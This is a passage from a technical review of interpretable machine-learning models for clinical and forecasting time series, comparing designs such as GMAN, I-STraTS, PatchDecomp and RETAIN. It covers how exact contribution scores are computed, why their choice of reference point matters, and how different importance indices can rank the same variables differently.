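- poison only: b + c > τ
- antidote only: a + d > τ
- both: b + d < τ

Adding the first and last inequalities gives a + b + c + d < 2τ. Adding the middle two gives a + b + c + d > 2τ, which contradicts the first sum, so no choice of the four numbers works. A deeper network for the shape functions would not help, since it would still produce only four numbers.

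GMAN avoids this limit by letting the designer group variables. Within a group, one network transforms each variable's total, the model adds the results, and a second network g transforms the sum. If a group has two variables, each total is 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent", and the first network leaves the totals unchanged, then g(s) = s(2 − s) computes exclusive-or, because it returns 1 when s is 1 and 0 when s is 0 or 2.

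The group's output enters the log-odds as a single term, and there is no exact way to divide it between the variables within the model. When both poison and antidote are present, the term is 0, but removing either would raise it to 1. The designer also has to decide in advance which variables may interact, because the model still only adds the outputs of different groups.

Context-dependent weights are another way to represent interactions. *A Factored Generalized Additive Model for Clinical Decision Support in the Operating Room* (2019) describes a model that transforms each time-varying feature separately and multiplies the result by a weight, which a network computes from the patient's static features alone. A fixed characteristic such as age could therefore change the effect of blood pressure, which I-STraTS does not allow, but one time-varying feature cannot change the effect of another.

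The weights in I-STraTS depend on all the measurements, which is enough for the model to represent exclusive-or. Suppose every record has one observation for the poison and one for the antidote, each either "present" or "absent", and their observation scores are always −1 and +1, respectively. If the attention network gives the poison a weight of 0.75 and the antidote 0.25 when neither or both are present, the log-odds are −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5. If it swaps these weights when only one is present, the log-odds are −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5. With a threshold of 0, all four predictions are correct.

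The contribution scores in this example are exact but misleading. The poison's contribution is always negative, even for a patient who took the poison and received no antidote. The interaction is entirely in the weights, and none of the listed contributions shows it. In a grouped GMAN, the designer at least knows which terms contain interactions.

### How GMAN performed

On the 2012 PhysioNet data, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.766 for GMAN. The best of nine other networks, Shukla and Marlin's interpolation-prediction network, reached 0.725. Both scores are well below the 0.843 that Nie and colleagues' logistic regression reached on data from the same competition.

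That comparison is invalid, because the two scores very probably belong to different tasks. The scores for the nine other networks come from *Graph-Guided Network for Irregularly Sampled Multivariate Time Series* (Zhang, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues, 2021). According to its appendix, the label in this dataset records whether a stay lasted more than three days, which was true of about 93% of the patients. The GMAN paper calls the task mortality prediction, but *SUPERMAN* (Bechler-Speicher, Zerio and colleagues, 2025), a fuller paper on the same design, uses the same 11,988 patients and the splits from Zhang's group, and describes the task as predicting length of stay. If GMAN did predict death, its lead over the other nine networks would be meaningless, because they predicted length of stay.

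Scores from papers that split patients differently into training and test sets are not directly comparable, even when the task is the same. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the standard deviation for an ordinary Transformer was 0.056, which is larger than GMAN's lead of 0.041.

The GMAN result also provides little evidence about the accuracy of a plain sum, because the tested model put seven variables related to breathing into one group, including blood oxygen, respiration rate and whether the patient was on a ventilator. Only the other 29 variables had separate terms.

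*SUPERMAN* also reports a test on Danish health registers, in which the model used 17 routine laboratory tests to distinguish 8,567 people later diagnosed with Crohn's disease from an equal number of controls. Its AUPRC was 0.839, against 0.834 for GRU-D, the recurrent network from the previous section, so the additive structure across groups did not reduce accuracy here. The grouping did lose some detail. Six kinds of white-cell count shared one group, so the model can score them together but cannot separate out the contribution of the neutrophils.

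Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also retrained the Crohn's model with parts removed. Setting ρ to 1 everywhere, which discards the elapsed times, lowered the AUPRC by about 12%. Replacing the learned function within groups with a simple average lowered it by 20%. It is hard to explain why this loss is larger than the 18% from removing the learned shape functions and distance function altogether. The modified versions kept the settings chosen for the full model, so these figures may overstate the importance of each part.

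### PatchDecomp: scoring stretches of a series

When forecasting from regular hourly data, scoring each reading would produce a very long list. *PatchDecomp* (Tomioka and Yoshimura, 2026) instead scores stretches of the input, called patches. One of its tasks was to forecast the next 24 hourly electricity prices from the past week. The inputs were the prices, two further series such as forecasts of demand and wind power, and the month, weekday and hour. A 24-hour patch might be "yesterday's prices" or "tomorrow's expected demand".

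The model works in four steps:

1. It standardizes each series by its mean and standard deviation over the input window and cuts it into patches.
2. It encodes each patch separately as a vector, using the patch's values, its position in time and any static information.
3. A single attention layer computes how much weight each input patch gets for the day to be forecast, and pools the patch vectors by these weights. The model adds a second sum of the same vectors, with learned weights that are the same for every input.
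4. A linear layer turns the pooled vector into 24 prices on the standardized scale. The model then multiplies them by the standard deviation of the past prices and adds their mean.

Only the encoding in step 2 is nonlinear, and it does not mix patches. Given the attention weights, everything after the encoding is a sum, so each patch has an exact contribution to each of the 24 prices. The input has 47 patches, covering a week of six series and the coming day for five of them, so each forecast has 1,128 contributions. These are in units of price because the model outputs a price without applying a sigmoid.

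PatchDecomp uses less context than I-STraTS. A patch's raw attention number depends only on the patch itself and the day to be forecast, and the other patches affect its weight only through the softmax. A single weighted average of this kind cannot represent exclusive-or. The average exceeds a threshold τ exactly when the sum of the terms exp(a_i) × (s_i − τ) is positive, and the proof above applies to this plain sum. PatchDecomp can represent some interactions between patches because it combines several such averages with the second sum in step 3.

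Context also enters through the standardization. A price spike on Monday raises the mean and standard deviation for the whole week, which changes the model's inputs for Tuesday. The mean that the model adds back at the end does not belong to any single patch, so the attention contributions explain how a forecast departs from the past week's average price. Static information, such as a product category, has no score of its own because the model adds it to every patch before encoding.

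Tomioka and Yoshimura compared the model with five other forecasters on five electricity markets, training each model five times. The table shows the mean absolute error (lower is better) for the four most accurate models. The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) combines a recurrent network with attention and provides variable importances, but does not split its forecasts into contributions.

| Market | PatchDecomp | TFT | NHITS | NBEATSx |
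|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic countries | 2.26 | 2.11 | 2.22 | 2.27 |
| Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland | 3.23 | 3.40 | 3.39 | 3.42 |
| Belgium | 5.36 | 5.37 | 5.60 | 5.54 |
| France | 4.70 | 4.59 | 4.73 | 4.72 |
| Germany | 4.96 | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.80 |

PatchDecomp was the most accurate model in the American market and, narrowly, in Belgium. TFT was the most accurate in the other three, including Germany, where PatchDecomp came fourth with an error 8% higher than TFT's. In these markets, an exact split reduced accuracy little or not at all.

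The results were more mixed on standard single-series benchmarks. On hourly readings from an electrical transformer, with forecasts 192 steps ahead, PatchDecomp had the lowest mean squared error of ten models, at 0.383. On readings taken every 15 minutes, its error was 0.569, against 0.333 for a simple linear model. Tomioka and Yoshimura attribute the good hourly results to strong cycles shorter than a patch. Their patches had at most 48 steps, which covers two days of hourly data but only 12 hours of 15-minute data, too short for a daily cycle.

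### Densely sampled signals

An electrocardiogram (ECG) may contain 300 samples per second. A single sample means almost nothing, because the information is in the shape of the wave. An additive model for such signals has to let neighbouring samples interact before it adds up their contributions.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse learned kernels for interpretable and efficient medical time series processing*, do this with a single layer. Their model learns a set of kernels, which are short template waveforms. It slides each kernel along the ECG, measures at every position how well the signal matches the template, adds a constant, and replaces negative results with zero. The average over all positions gives one number φ_m per kernel, and a linear layer combines these numbers into a score for each diagnosis:

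z = w_1 φ_1 + … + w_M φ_M + (terms for the power spectrum) + b

The power spectrum measures how strongly each frequency is present in the whole signal. Since φ_m is an average over positions, each short window of the ECG has its own exact term. Observations within a window interact nonlinearly, and the terms from different windows are added.

Chen and colleagues map the result onto the ECG by spreading each window's term evenly over the samples in the window. The map leaves out the power-spectrum terms, so it is not a complete split of z, though they describe it as the precise contribution of each part of the signal. The even spreading is also a convention, since the kernel may have responded to one sharp peak within the window.

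The largest version has 47,600 parameters, less than 1% of the 6.4 million in the deep network it was compared with. On recordings from other hospitals, it detected atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, with an AUROC of 0.802, against 0.761 for the deep network. It was also better at recognizing normal rhythm (0.953 against 0.926), but much worse at recognizing the mixed category of other rhythm disorders (0.551 against 0.710).

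The demonstration of the map used a different condition, first-degree heart block, because it is defined by a single local feature, a long delay within each beat. The map highlighted that delay. Atrial fibrillation would have been a harder test because its sign is irregular spacing between beats. A sum over windows can reflect how often a waveform occurs, but it cannot be used to compare two beats that are further apart than the length of a kernel. Only the power spectrum, which the map omits, covers the whole recording.

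A deeper network can look at a wider neighbourhood before the sum. Early, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning*, take existing convolutional networks, which compute a vector z_j for each time point from the signal around it, and replace only the final pooling step. They call the framework MILLET and compare four pooling rules:

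- Attention pooling gives each vector a weight a_j between 0 and 1, averages the weighted vectors and classifies the result.
- Instance pooling classifies every time point separately and averages the class scores.
- Additive pooling multiplies each vector by its weight, classifies the product and averages the scores.
- Conjunctive pooling, their own proposal, classifies the unweighted vector, multiplies the class score by a_j and averages.

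If the classifier is linear, the derivation behind the design rule also splits the output of attention pooling into one term per time point. Early and colleagues treat attention pooling as the exception because it yields only weights and no separate scores for each class, but with a linear classifier this difference is only in what the model reports. The last two rules are then also nearly the same, differing only in whether a_j multiplies the classifier's constant.

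The rules were tested on artificial web-traffic data with ten classes, nine of which had a distinctive pattern inserted at a known place. The new pooling, which splits the prediction into time points, raised the average accuracy of three networks from 0.850 to 0.874.

A time point's score in MILLET still reflects its neighbourhood, as in the mixing example in the previous section. When the inserted pattern consisted of isolated spikes, the model highlighted the regions around them. An early version also assigned importance to the two ends of the series, because the networks padded them with zeros and responded to the artificial edges this created. Padding with the boundary value instead reduced the problem.

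*Transparent Networks for Multivariate Time Series* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2024) presents a generalized additive time-series model that separates the variables rather than the time points. It first processes each variable with an independent network, as GMAN does. A second module then learns patterns across time steps from the resulting representations.

### Chain-of-Influence: scores without an exact sum

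At the least restrictive extreme, a model can mix all its inputs with one another and derive its explanation from some of its internal numbers. *Chain-of-Influence* (Li and Padman, 2025) starts from RETAIN's two sets of weights, α for the time steps and β for the entries of each embedding. The model multiplies the embeddings by β and passes them through a stack of Transformer layers, which mix the time steps. It then multiplies the results by α, averages them, and passes the average through a two-layer network with a ReLU.

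The Transformer layers violate condition 1 of the design rule and the final network violates condition 3, but together they let the model represent practically any interaction, including an exclusive-or between two laboratory values measured months apart.

Its explanations have two parts. The local contribution of feature i at time t is

C(t, i) = α_t × (sum over the entries k of β_tk × W_emb[k, i]) × x_ti

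This is RETAIN's contribution formula without the output weights W. The influence of one feature on a later one is the product of their local contributions and the average attention between the two time steps.

The local contributions and influences do not add up to the log-odds, and their formulas do not contain the model's last layer. Reversing the sign of that layer's weights and constant would turn every high-risk patient into a low-risk one but leave all the contributions and influences unchanged. A positive C(t, i) therefore does not mean that the feature raised the predicted risk. The influence between two features is also positive when both have negative local contributions.

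The scores may still be a rough guide to what the model is sensitive to. When Li and Padman masked features in kidney patients' records, the log-odds changed by 0.51 on average for the highest-ranked feature and by 0.11 for a low-ranked one. But a score can predict which deletions matter without being a term in a sum that gives the prediction.

The additional freedom improved the AUROC only slightly on MIMIC-IV, where Chain-of-Influence scored 0.950 and RETAIN 0.944 for predicting death in hospital. On the second dataset, the scores for predicting progression to kidney failure were 0.960 and 0.930, but only 86 of the 1,422 patients progressed, so the difference is uncertain. The models differed more on MIMIC-IV in F1 score, which combines precision and recall at a fixed threshold. Chain-of-Influence scored 0.865 and RETAIN 0.667. At that threshold, RETAIN flagged every patient who died, but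 half of the patients it flagged survived. A different threshold might have narrowed the gap.

### The designs side by side

The table runs roughly from the least context to the most.

| Design | Unit scored | Where context enters | Exact sum? | Interactions it can represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMAN without groups | One reading | Weights, from the times of the same variable's readings | Yes | None between measured values |
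| Factored additive model | One time-varying feature | Weights, from static features | Yes | Static features with time-varying ones |
| GMAN with groups | One group of variables | A nonlinear function inside the group | Yes, by group | Those within a group |
| Sparse-kernel ECG model | One short window | Inside the window, and through the power spectrum | Yes, but the published map omits the spectrum | Those within a window |
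| PatchDecomp | One patch, for each forecast step | The softmax and the standardization | Yes, with the mean price as an extra term | Some between patches |
| MILLET, conjunctive pooling | One time point | Convolutions before the scoring | Yes, but each term describes a neighbourhood | Those within the neighbourhood |
| RETAIN | One code at one visit | Weights, mainly from later visits | Yes | Between codes, through the weights |
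| I-STraTS | One reading | Weights, from all readings | Yes | Between readings, but not with age or sex |
| Chain-of-Influence | One feature at one time step, or a pair of them | Every layer | No | Practically any |

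## Computing the scores for one prediction

Computing contribution scores takes a single run of the trained model and some multiplication. Choosing the baseline from which to measure them is harder, because the same prediction can be split exactly in many ways, and different splits can rank the variables differently.

### The procedure

For I-STraTS, the steps are:

1. Prepare the record exactly as in training. I-STraTS expects each variable, and also age and sex, in standard deviations from its training mean. Tipirneni and Reddy capped the number of readings per record in MIMIC-III at the 99th percentile, so the surplus readings of the longest records never reach the model and have no score.
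2. Run the model with dropout off. (Dropout disables random parts of a network during training.) Store the weight α_i of each reading and its embedding e_i as it was before the Transformer.
3. Compute each observation score s_i, using only the part of the output layer's weight vector that applies to the pooled embedding. The rest of that vector applies to age and sex.
4. Multiply each observation score by its weight α_i to get the contribution score.
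5. Multiply each static feature, such as age, by its own output weight. Add these products and the output layer's constant, or intercept, to the sum of the contribution scores.
6. Check that the total equals the model's log-odds, apart from rounding error. If the software returns only a probability p, convert it with ln(p / (1 − p)).

The last step reveals a forgotten intercept, dropout left on, or the use of the Transformer's mixed vectors in place of the original embeddings. If scores are attached to the wrong readings, for example because a program sorted the record, the total stays the same and this step misses the error.

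For RETAIN, the values to store are the visit weights α_j and the vectors β_j. Both change when the patient makes another visit, so the scores of all earlier visits must be recomputed.

The following record, with invented numbers, has four readings.

| Input | Observation score s_i | Weight α_i | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate 2.0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lactate 6.0 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Heart rate 80 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
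| Heart rate 120 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Age | | | 0.5 |
| Intercept | | | −2.0 |
| Log-odds | | | 0.3 |

The readings contribute 1.8 in total. With age and the intercept, the log-odds come to 0.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.574.

Real records are much longer, so most weights are tiny. For the 85-year-old woman with 380 readings, I-STraTS predicted a 94% risk of death. The average weight per reading was 1/380, or about 0.0026, but Tipirneni and Reddy report that her lactate readings contributed an average of 0.175 each. A reading with the average weight would need an observation score of 67 to contribute that much, so the model very probably gave her lactate readings far more than the average weight.

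### Why contributions are not percentage points

How much age's contribution of 0.5 changes the probability depends on which terms have already been added. The intercept alone gives a probability of 11.9%. Adding the age term first raises this to 18.2%, a gain of 6.3 percentage points. Adding it last, after all four readings, raises the probability from 45.0% to 57.4%, a gain of 12.4 points. The second gain is larger because the sigmoid curve is steepest at 50%.

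Probability changes don't add up either. Subtracting each of the five terms in turn from the full total, and putting it back before the next, gives changes that sum to 53.7 points. But the final probability is only 45.5 points above that of the intercept alone. (These subtractions leave the weights as they are, whereas deleting a reading from the record would change them.)

A contribution multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by a fixed factor. The 1.6 from the high lactate multiplies them by exp(1.6), or about 5, whatever the other terms are. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) describes two people whose odds both increase by a factor of 5. One person's risk rises from 10% to 36% and the other's from 25% to 62.5%, so only the second crosses a threshold of 50%.

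Even specialists find this conversion difficult. Dervovic and colleagues analysed answers from 36 AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan, who saw the coefficients of small models and had to predict how changing one input would affect the output. When asked how much the output of a logistic regression would change, participants most often answered "don't know", and wrong answers outnumbered right ones. The study used coefficients, but contribution scores are on the same scale and need the same conversion.

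Dervovic and colleagues propose replacing the sigmoid with a straight line, cut off at 0 and 1. Between those limits, one unit of log-odds always equals 19.2 percentage points. Participants mostly judged the size of changes correctly with this version. In the four-reading example, the high lactate would add 30.8 points, and the total would be 55.8% instead of 57.4%.

On financial data, the replacement reduced the AUROC by at most about 0.003. It suits hospital mortality less well, because it changes every predicted risk below about 7% to 0% and every predicted risk above about 93% to 100%. With a death rate near 10%, many survivors would have a predicted risk of 0%. The 85-year-old woman's predicted risk would be 100%.

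### How much comes from taking the measurement at all

An I-STraTS observation score has three parts: A for the variable, B for the value and C for the time. Multiplying each part by the weight splits the contribution into the same three parts. Suppose the lactate reading of 6.0, with its observation score of 4, has A = 1.2, B = 2.4 and C = 0.4. With a weight of 0.4, its contribution of 1.6 splits into 0.48 for the variable, 0.96 for the value and 0.16 for the time.

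It is tempting to attribute the 0.48 to the fact that someone measured lactate, and the 0.96 to the result. But B need not be zero for an average result, because the network that computes it has a constant inside its tanh function. Suppose that B is 0.3 for a lactate level at the training average. The contribution then has two parts:

- 0.4 × (1.2 + 0.3 + 0.4) = 0.76 is what an average lactate reading at the same hour would contribute with the same weight.
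- 0.4 × (2.4 − 0.3) = 0.84 comes from the difference between this result and an average one.

Nearly half of the contribution therefore comes from the measurement having been taken, whatever its value. The calculation keeps the weight at 0.4, although the model might well assign a different weight to an average reading.

This two-part split is also more stable than the split into A, B and C. Adding 1 to A for every variable and subtracting 1 from B at every value changes no observation score. Making the same exchange in the vectors behind A and B also leaves every embedding and prediction unchanged, and training doesn't determine which version results. This exchange would raise the variable's part from 0.48 to 0.88 and lower the value's part from 0.96 to 0.56, but the two-part split would still give 0.76 and 0.84.

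The part of the contribution that comes from taking the measurement can reflect real information, because doctors order more tests when they are worried. Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues (2019), in *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, found that lactate results were missing for more than 60% of patients in MIMIC-III. Logistic regression using only the presence or absence of 36 laboratory tests predicted death within 30 days of leaving the unit with an AUROC of 0.68. A table that lists only "lactate 6.0: 1.6" combines the effect of taking the measurement with the effect of its result.

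### A shift that changes the ranking but no prediction

The softmax weights in I-STraTS sum to one. Subtracting the same number c from every observation score therefore lowers the weighted sum by exactly c, and raising the intercept by c restores the total:

α_1 (s_1 − c) + … + α_n (s_n − c) + (b + c) = α_1 s_1 + … + α_n s_n + b

This holds for every record, however many readings it has. The table applies a shift of c = 3 to the example.

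| Input | Original contribution | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate 2.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Lactate 6.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Heart rate 80 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Heart rate 120 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Age | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Intercept | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| Log-odds | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Mean absolute contribution, lactate | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Mean absolute contribution, heart rate | 0.35 | 0.70 |

Lactate ranks above heart rate in one column and below it in the other. Two readings change sign between the columns, such as the heart rate of 120, which raises the risk in one and lowers it in the other. In this record, the two variables tie at a shift of 2, and heart rate ranks higher at any larger shift.

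A reading's contribution changes by its weight times c, so it changes most for readings with large weights. For the lactate reading of 6.0, the change is −1.2. The part for taking the measurement drops from 0.76 to −0.44, and the part for the unusual result stays at 0.84. The difference between two observation scores also stays the same, so the high lactate reading still scores 3 more than the low one.

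Post-hoc attribution has a similar problem. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network to recognize handwritten digits from pixels between 0 and 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate, which left every prediction unchanged. Multiplying each pixel by the slope of the output with respect to that pixel now gave different attributions, because the pixel values had changed and the slopes had not.

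The attributions from integrated gradients also changed when the baseline was an image of zeros, but not when it was the darkest pixel value in the data, because that value moved with the shift. But when Kindermans and colleagues instead added a checkerboard pattern to every image, and again compensated for it, the attributions changed for both baselines.

### Whether training could produce the shifted scores

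In a network that is already trained, the shift changes only the scores, not the network or its weights. It is harder to determine whether another training run could have produced the shifted scores directly. If so, two teams could train equally good models on the same data and publish different rankings without either having chosen c.

The shift can be built into the network by choosing a vector k whose product with the output weights, w · k, is 3, and subtracting it from every variable's lookup-table entry. Every embedding and every pooled vector then changes by −k, and raising the intercept by 3 restores the log-odds. This works only if the weights α_i stay the same.

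In I-STraTS the weights would not stay the same automatically, because the Transformer that computes them also receives the shifted embeddings. It would have to produce the old weights from the changed inputs. A constant vector added just before its first layer could cancel the shift exactly, but the published equations contain no such vector. The existing layers might cancel it approximately after further training. Different runs can therefore have different zero points at nearly the same accuracy, but an exact shift of any size is not guaranteed. Giving the Transformer its own embeddings would make every shift possible.

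### Why RETAIN has a fixed zero

In RETAIN, a code that is absent from a visit contributes zero, because its input is 0 and the embedding step adds no constant. A shift like the one above would change the predictions, because adding a vector to every column of the embedding matrix would affect a visit with ten codes ten times as much as a visit with one. β would then scale the effect differently at each visit, so no single change to the intercept could compensate.

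Each RETAIN contribution is thus relative to a visit at which nobody recorded the code, rather than to an average patient. A positive contribution raises the output above what it would be without that term, but the total can still be negative. In an example from Choi and colleagues, a patient's several heart-related codes made positive contributions, but the predicted risk of heart failure was only 24.7%, or log-odds of −1.11. If RETAIN receives measured values instead of codes, the reference is the value 0, which is the average for standardized inputs but an impossible level for many raw laboratory values.

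The reference point is less clear when RETAIN predicts several outcomes at once. Choi and colleagues used a sigmoid for heart failure, but the general version ends in a softmax over the possible outcomes, so each code has one contribution per outcome. A softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs. If a code contributes 0.8 to death, 0.5 to transfer and 0.2 to discharge, subtracting 1 from each gives −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8 without changing the predicted probabilities.

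*Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents six models of three outcomes that make identical predictions, even though all three curves rise in one model, fall in another and oscillate in a third. The paper's remedy for this ambiguity is to choose the smoothest equivalent version whose curves rise and fall with the average predicted probabilities.

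They applied it to a model of infant deaths in the United States. The usual display shows each cause of death relative to survival, and its curves suggested that low birthweight raised the risk of death from almost every cause. In the adjusted version, the smallest babies were less likely than others to die in an accident.

With only two outcomes, the difference between their contributions is the contribution to the log-odds, and the problem disappears.

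### Choosing a reference point

The standard remedy in additive models is to centre the scores. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) uses a separate network for each input feature. It subtracts each feature's average score over the training data and adjusts a single constant so that the average prediction matches the observed rate. A negative score then lowers the predicted probability relative to that rate, and a positive score raises it. *DNAMite* (2024), an additive model for survival times, also makes each feature's scores sum to zero over the training data.

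This recipe doesn't transfer directly to I-STraTS. In an ordinary additive model, the subtracted averages add up to a constant because every feature occurs once in every record with a weight of 1. In I-STraTS, their sum varies between records. Suppose the average observation score is 2 for lactate and 0 for heart rate. After centring, the four readings contribute −0.1, 0.8, −0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 0.8 instead of 1.8.

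The missing 1.0 is the average lactate score (2) multiplied by the total lactate weight (0.5). It would be 0 for a patient without a lactate reading, so a fixed intercept cannot include it. A table of centred scores needs an extra line for this amount, which depends on which variables doctors measured and how much weight the model gave them.

Subtracting the same number from every observation score avoids the extra line. A natural choice is the average of the time-series part over all training records. If this average is 1.2, the readings contribute −0.02, 1.12, −0.66 and 0.16, and the intercept becomes −0.8. The four contributions sum to 0.6, the amount by which this patient's readings raise the log-odds above the average. Lactate again ranks above heart rate, with a mean absolute contribution of 0.57 against 0.41.

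Another option is to use a fixed baseline record, such as that of a stable patient with normal results. The model's time-series part for this record serves as c, and the sum of the contributions shows how far a patient's readings move the log-odds from the baseline. This may be closer to what a doctor wants to know, but the scores will depend on who chose the record and how. Kindermans and colleagues also treat the reference point as a choice that depends on the task.

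Whichever option is used, the published table should give the value of c or the baseline record so that readers can convert between versions.

I-STraTS as published has no such step for the readings, but standardization has the same effect for age. It sets the average age in the training data to 0, so age contributes nothing for a patient of average age. In the 85-year-old's case, the first two rows of the published table are age, at 0.458, and lactate, at 0.175 per reading. The age score is relative to the average age, while the lactate score is relative to whatever zero point training happened to produce. A different c would change the lactate score but not the age score, so the order of these two rows has no fixed meaning.

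### What centring leaves open

Centring stops constants from moving between terms. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) shows that the terms can still vary when inputs are correlated. If two inputs always have the same value, a model can divide the credit between them in any way without changing its predictions. Haemoglobin and haematocrit, two measures of red blood cells that usually come from the same sample, are close to this case.

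The correlation can be less obvious. In one test on artificial data, the fifth variable was the square of the third plus a little noise, and only the fifth directly affected the outcome. An additive network had an average error of 0.528 when it received the fifth variable and 0.539 when it received the third instead. The difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, so accuracy alone hardly shows which of the two variables directly affects the outcome.

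The contributions can also vary because many sets of attention weights can give exactly the same output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) prove in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that this can happen if a sequence has more elements than its vectors have entries, even when all the weights must be positive and sum to one. In the four-reading example, the weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 also give a total of 1.8, but the contributions are 0.2, 1.2, −0.2 and 0.6. For a record with 380 readings and embeddings of 50 numbers, the weights could change in at least 329 independent directions without affecting the pooled vector.

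A trained network produces one set of weights for each record, so its contribution scores correctly describe its computation. The proof shows that another network with the same embeddings and outputs could have different weights, and therefore different scores.

Brunner and colleagues propose "effective attention", which removes the component of the weights that has no influence on the output. In the middle layers of the language model BERT, this removed a peak in the weights at the marker that separates two sentences. However, effective weights can be negative and are no longer shares of a whole. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) describes a different projection that also makes the weights unique but keeps them positive and summing to one. Either method could provide a standard set of weights for an additive network, but the resulting scores would describe an equivalent, standardized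 version of the computation, not the weights the network actually used.

Coefficients that depend on context can move one variable's effect into another variable's term. Richman and Wüthrich (2021), in *LocalGLMnet*, present a network in which each input's contribution is its value times a coefficient computed from all the inputs, much as in RETAIN. Suppose the coefficient for lactate is the heart rate divided by the lactate level. At a lactate of 6 and a heart rate of 120, the coefficient is 20, so the lactate term is 6 × 20 = 120, which is the heart rate. Richman and Wüthrich mention this possibility but did not see it in their tests, and they suggest that the form of the model makes training tend towards the natural solution.

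Training the model several times shows how much of this freedom matters in practice. Agarwal and colleagues plot the curves from a set of models on top of each other to show where they differ. *DNAMite* trains one model on each of several splits of the data and adds error bars to the average curve. For an attention model, the equivalent is to give every trained model the same reference point and then compute each model's scores for the same patient. Otherwise, the scores could differ only because the reference points do.

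## Averaging the scores into a variable ranking

A model can produce several hundred contribution scores for one patient's day in intensive care. To say which variables matter most, researchers reduce the scores to one number per variable, called an importance index. There is no standard formula for the index, and reasonable formulas can rank the same variables in opposite orders.

### Four formulas

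The simplest indexes use the scores from a single record.

| Index | Calculation for one variable | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | Add up its scores and divide by the number of readings | How much does one reading raise or lower the log-odds on average? |
| Mean absolute value | Drop the minus signs, then average | How large is the contribution of one reading, whatever its direction? |
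| Sum per record | Add up its scores | How much do all the readings together add to the log-odds? |
| Share of the total | Add up its absolute scores and divide by the absolute scores of all variables | What part of all the positive and negative contributions comes from this variable? |

The next table applies them to an invented record. It has 20 heart-rate readings that contribute 0.05 each, two lactate readings that contribute 0.3 each, and two temperature readings that contribute +0.5 and −0.5.

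| Variable | Signed mean | Mean absolute value | Sum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 38% |
| Lactate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 23% |
| Temperature | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 38% |

Lactate ranks highest by signed mean, temperature by mean absolute value, and heart rate by sum. All the figures are correct. One lactate reading contributes more than one heart-rate reading, but the 20 heart-rate readings together contribute more than the two lactate readings.

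### When positive and negative scores cancel

Opposite scores should cancel only when they belong to the same patient. If one patient's temperature readings contribute +0.5 and −0.5, temperature adds nothing overall to that patient's log-odds, so an index of 0 is right. If the two scores come from different patients, temperature contributes to both predictions, so an average of 0 is misleading.

An index from environmental monitoring has this problem. In *SERT*, Shoari Nejad, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) forecast conditions in Dublin Bay seven hours ahead. Their simpler model, SST-ANN, uses the same three-part embeddings as I-STraTS but has no Transformer or attention weights. An observation's contribution is its embedding multiplied by the output weights. To rank the variables, they average each one's signed contributions over one or more forecasts, then drop the minus signs from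 the averages and convert them to percentages. Opposite scores cancel in the averaging, before the signs are dropped. In the invented record, this index gives lactate 86%, heart rate 14% and temperature 0%.

In additive models for ordinary tables, a variable's importance is usually defined as the average absolute size of its contribution over the training records (Bosschieter, França and colleagues, 2026, *The most important features in generalized additive models*). Researchers aggregate post-hoc attributions in much the same way. The time-series toolkit in *KnowIt* (Theunissen, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) combines absolute attributions over predictions, variables or time steps, and *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) ranks variables by the absolute size of SHAP values integrated over time.

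In an ordinary table, each variable has one value per record. In a time series it can have many, so we have to decide whether to add up a record's readings before or after dropping the signs. Bosschieter and colleagues faced the same choice for groups of related variables. They add up the group's contributions within each record, take the absolute value of the total, and average over records:

importance of a group = average over records of |c_1 + c_2 + … + c_k|

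Here c_1 to c_k are the contributions of the group's members. Taking absolute values before summing would give |c_1| + |c_2| + … + |c_k|, which is never smaller than |c_1 + c_2 + … + c_k| and equals the sum of the members' separate importances.

One of their tests on artificial data shows how much the choice can matter. The label is 1 whenever x is greater than z, and z is always close to x. The contributions of x and z are often large but have opposite signs and mostly cancel, so the importance of the pair is lower than that of either variable alone.

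The contributions from repeated readings of one variable can cancel out. In GMAN, for example, an earlier and a later lactate reading can have weights of opposite sign, so their contributions largely cancel if the lactate level is stable. Adding the contributions before taking the absolute value correctly shows that lactate contributed little, whereas taking absolute values first makes it look important.

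### How often a variable appears in the record

Kwon and colleagues published both sums and means for a real dataset, and the two rank the variables differently. For each patient, RetainVis sums each code's contribution scores over all visits. This gives 1,400 totals, one for each treatment, diagnosis and prescription code, with zero for any code that never appears in the patient's visits. The totals add up to the patient's log-odds.

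They then added up these lists for the patients who developed heart failure. In one version, they divided each code's total by the number of patients, and in the other, by the number of times the code appeared. Dividing the first result by the second gives the code's average number of appearances per patient, shown in the last column.

| Code | Average per patient | Average per appearance | Appearances per patient |
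|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertensive diseases | 0.532 | 0.134 | 4.0 |
| Ischaemic heart diseases | 0.200 | 0.156 | 1.3 |
| Bisoprolol (a heart drug) | 0.156 | 0.523 | 0.3 |
| Prothrombin time (a clotting test) | 0.088 | 0.299 | 0.3 |

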